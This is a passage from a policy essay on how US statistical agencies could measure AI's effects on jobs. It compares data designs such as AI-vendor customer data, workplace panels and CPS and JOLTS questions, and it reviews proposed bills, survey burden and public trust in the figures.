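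For example, an AI company might report that a wholesaler started using its models in March and doubled its use by June. The Census Bureau could then compare the change in the wholesaler's hiring after March with the change at similar firms. It would know how much AI the firm used without relying on how a manager interpreted a survey question.

The data would have gaps. A worker's personal chatbot account might not be traceable to her employer, and a firm that buys AI inside other software might not appear on any AI company's customer list. If only some AI companies took part, many firms that use AI would end up in the comparison group, making the measured effect too small. An AI company could also redefine its usage measures, or stop sharing data if the results became embarrassing.

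The Labor Department is already collecting some private-sector data. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that have agreed to share data and that the findings would be public, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners that have promised data and insights, including employers, recruiters and software companies. The list does not include ADP or Anthropic, the sources of the payroll and AI-use data in the best-known study of young workers.

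The partners haven't necessarily promised the customer-level data that matching would require. The AEA committee also warned that the data firms share with researchers may be unrepresentative. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data, while those with better outcomes often do, the evidence, including any from a voluntary hub, will understate displacement.

### Following workplaces and their workers

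From 1999 until the mid-2000s, Statistics Canada ran the Workplace and Employee Survey, which asked employers about their technology, hiring and organization, and a sample of their staff about their jobs, pay and use of computers. The survey followed workplaces from year to year and workers for two years, so researchers could connect a change at a workplace with what happened to its employees.

A similar survey for AI could ask the furniture wholesaler's manager when the firm installed invoice software and whether she had replaced clerks who left, and ask the clerks whether the software had taken over their work. If the manager said nothing had changed, but the clerks said they now handled twice as many invoices and two desks were empty, researchers would know to look more closely.

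A workplace panel would collect more detail about how AI changes jobs than any other design here, but its sample would be small. If the standard deviation is again 30 points, a panel of 6,000 workplaces, 30 percent of which adopted AI, could usually detect a difference of about 2.4 points in yearly employment growth between adopters and other workplaces. In an industry with 400 workplaces in the panel, the difference would have to be about 9 points. The survey would also need to follow workers who leave, since AI may have displaced them. Linking the panel to wage records would be the cheapest way to do this.

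A panel needs several years of funding before it can show much change, which makes it vulnerable to budget cuts. The United States could start with a panel it already plans to run, the next National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows young people for decades and begins collecting data in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation wants AI questions in the first round, so that researchers know who used AI before their careers diverged. Such data would be valuable for studying careers but would arrive too slowly to give an early warning.

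### Choosing warning signs in advance

More data also means more chances to find an alarming result by accident. If BLS tested 20 occupations every month, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would average one false alarm a month. The chance of at least one in any month would be 64 percent if the tests were independent.

Requiring the same result two months in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm for any one occupation from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. It would also reduce the chance of catching a real change in those two months from 80 percent to 64 percent. Both figures are less exact when the monthly samples overlap, because errors tend to persist from one month to the next. The right threshold depends on what an alarm would trigger. A low threshold makes sense if an alarm only leads to an extra survey, but paying benefits to displaced workers requires stronger evidence.

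Agencies could publish a short list of indicators before they know the results. For example, they might track hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 in the industries most exposed to AI, relative to other industries. If relative hiring fell by 5 percent for two quarters in a row, the Census Bureau would add questions about unfilled jobs to its next business survey. The rule should specify the age group, exposure measure, comparison group and data vintage, because changing any of these could reverse a borderline result.

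Indicators based on occupations could start from the groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). BLS would need to keep the original groups fixed, even if it also published updated ones. Otherwise the top group's employment trend could change from year to year just because the occupations in the group had changed.

Agencies should also say in advance what would count as evidence of no large effect. A flat unemployment rate among 300 respondents would not qualify, because a sample that small could easily miss a rise of several percentage points.

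### Burden and falling response rates

Employers already answer many surveys, and some proposals would give them new duties. David Kertai argues against such duties in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. He recommends commissioning studies and expanding existing surveys of firms and workers instead. He adds that AI often changes tasks before it changes employment, so counting only hires and layoffs would miss its early effects.

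This is a good argument against asking every employer to estimate AI's effect on its workforce, since the answers would be costly to collect and often wrong. It is a weaker argument against adding occupation codes to wage records. An employer would need to assign a code to each current worker once, and after that only to new hires and workers who changed jobs. The total burden would still be large because nearly every employer would have to report the codes, but they would be useful for much more than measuring AI's effects.

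Longer questionnaires could also reduce response rates, and the CPS response rate has already dropped from the low 90s to the upper 60s over the past 15 years. The survey has the same number of eligible households as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. In a sample this small, fewer than 50 changed answers could move the national unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

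If people who lose their jobs become less likely to answer, the results will be biased even with a larger sample. BLS could test whether AI questions affect response rates by asking them of a random half of new households and comparing how many in each half take part the next month.

BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer the CPS online. They tested the new form in 2025 with 8,000 new households and 8,000 that had recently finished the survey, and planned another limited test for 2026. Neither test is large enough to show whether people answer differently online. The agencies therefore propose a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months. It could detect a 0.25 percentage point difference in the unemployment rate with two months of data.

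They estimate that the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. They would add the parallel sample to the main one in the third year. If all of its expected 40,000 eligible households stayed, the smallest detectable rise in the earlier example would fall from 1.1 to about 0.85 points for the large group, and from 4.5 to 3.5 for the small one. The larger sample would help with every use of the CPS, but even a much larger household survey would be too small for many occupations.

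### Confidentiality and political pressure

Matching requires data that identify which firm bought AI and which workers it employed. Agencies can do the matching internally, use the data only for statistics, and publish only totals large enough to hide individual firms. An AI company might still worry about revealing its customers, and customers might not want the government to see how they use its products.

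The proposed Workforce Transparency Act would instead protect privacy by requiring participants to anonymize and aggregate their data before submitting it, according to the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) from Senator Warner's office. The data could cover which tasks people use AI for, where they use it, and how use changes over time, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). The bill would make it easier to share data safely and would improve measures of adoption. But agencies could not match a total for "insurers in Ohio" to any particular insurer's payroll, so the data would not meet the needs of the strongest matched studies.

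People also have to believe the results. In 2025 President Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that interference could undermine confidence in the figures. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner in August 2026. Sonderling instead traces the loss of trust to a large downward revision to job growth published after the 2024 election.

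The AI Workforce Hub faces a similar problem because the Labor Department leads it, with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis as collaborators. Sonderling has said he expects AI to change jobs and create new ones more than it eliminates them. He may be right, but a finding of few job losses under his leadership would be more convincing if statisticians controlled the methods and release dates, and outside researchers could check the data. Announcing in advance which indicators the hub will use would also help, because officials could not later choose whichever figure suited them.

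### Where the proposals stand

The nine senators sent their letter on March 5, 2026, after a directive in that year's budget agreement encouraged BLS to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including job losses. Apart from the planned time-use questions, BLS has mostly responded by publishing exposure categories. Neither the CPS nor JOLTS had AI questions by mid-2026. The plan for modernizing the CPS suggests that the survey could eventually help identify AI's effects as part of a later redesign.

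The Labor Department's hub has developed faster. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported in April that the hub would combine public and private data in recurring analyses and plan for a range of possible AI effects. By late August the department had signed agreements with several technology companies.

Several bills would go further, including the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), known as the AI DATA Act, which has sponsors from both parties. According to Senator Kelly's office, in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require AI questions in BTOS every quarter for ten years. It would also give JOLTS, the time-use survey and the longitudinal surveys explicit authority in law. Quarterly questions would clearly improve on two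 supplements almost two years apart, but a decade of data will be much less useful if the wording changes without split samples.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies to report layoffs, hires and unfilled posts that they attribute to AI, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. Built In, a technology news site, says they would have to report every quarter. Including unfilled posts would address a gap in layoff notices, but the answers would still depend on what managers know and are willing to admit.

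| Bill | Main provision for data | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI DATA Act | Quarterly AI questions in BTOS and a yearly report | Went to a Senate committee on June 10, 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary sharing of aggregated AI-use data | Went to a Senate committee on April 30, 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Senate subcommittee hearing on July 29, 2026 |
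| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly company reports on jobs affected by AI | Introduced in the Senate |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Reports from private employers on AI's effects | Awaited the governor's signature in August 2026 |

Agencies could start some of the work without waiting for these bills. The Census Bureau could run split samples in a survey it already conducts every two weeks, and it already has the survey answers and wage records it would need to link. Nationwide occupation codes would improve the evidence more, but they require cooperation from the states. I expect linked records to give the best early evidence at a modest cost, and the new-hire directory to be the fastest way to spot a problem.

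The table compares the designs. Its figures for detectable changes use the simplified assumptions above, and the ratings for trust are judgments.

| Design | Delay | Smallest detectable change | Evidence that AI is the cause | Comparability over time | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core question with split samples | Weeks | Wording effect of 1.6 points in one round | None, because it measures adoption | Strong | High if the agency publishes both versions |
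| Monthly CPS questions | Weeks for totals, about two years to follow workers | Unemployment rise of about 1 point in large groups, 4.5 or more in small ones | Weak | Good, if BLS tests the move online | Fairly high, but falling response is a risk |
| AI questions in JOLTS | One to two months | Share of businesses reporting AI layoffs rising from 1% to 1.5% | Weak | Poor for stated causes, better for AI use | Moderate |
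| Business surveys linked to payrolls | About nine months, less with new-hire data | 1.4 points of yearly employment growth | Moderate to good | Good if AI questions stay consistent | High |
| Occupation codes on wage records | About nine months, longer with tax returns | Very small, because the count is nearly complete | Weak without data on AI use | Good if states use the same codes | High |
| AI companies' customer data | Potentially a few months | Depends on how many companies take part | Moderate to good | Poor if companies change their measures or leave | Low without independent checks |
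| Workplace panel | A year or more | 2.4 points of yearly employment growth | Good | Good while funding lasts | High |
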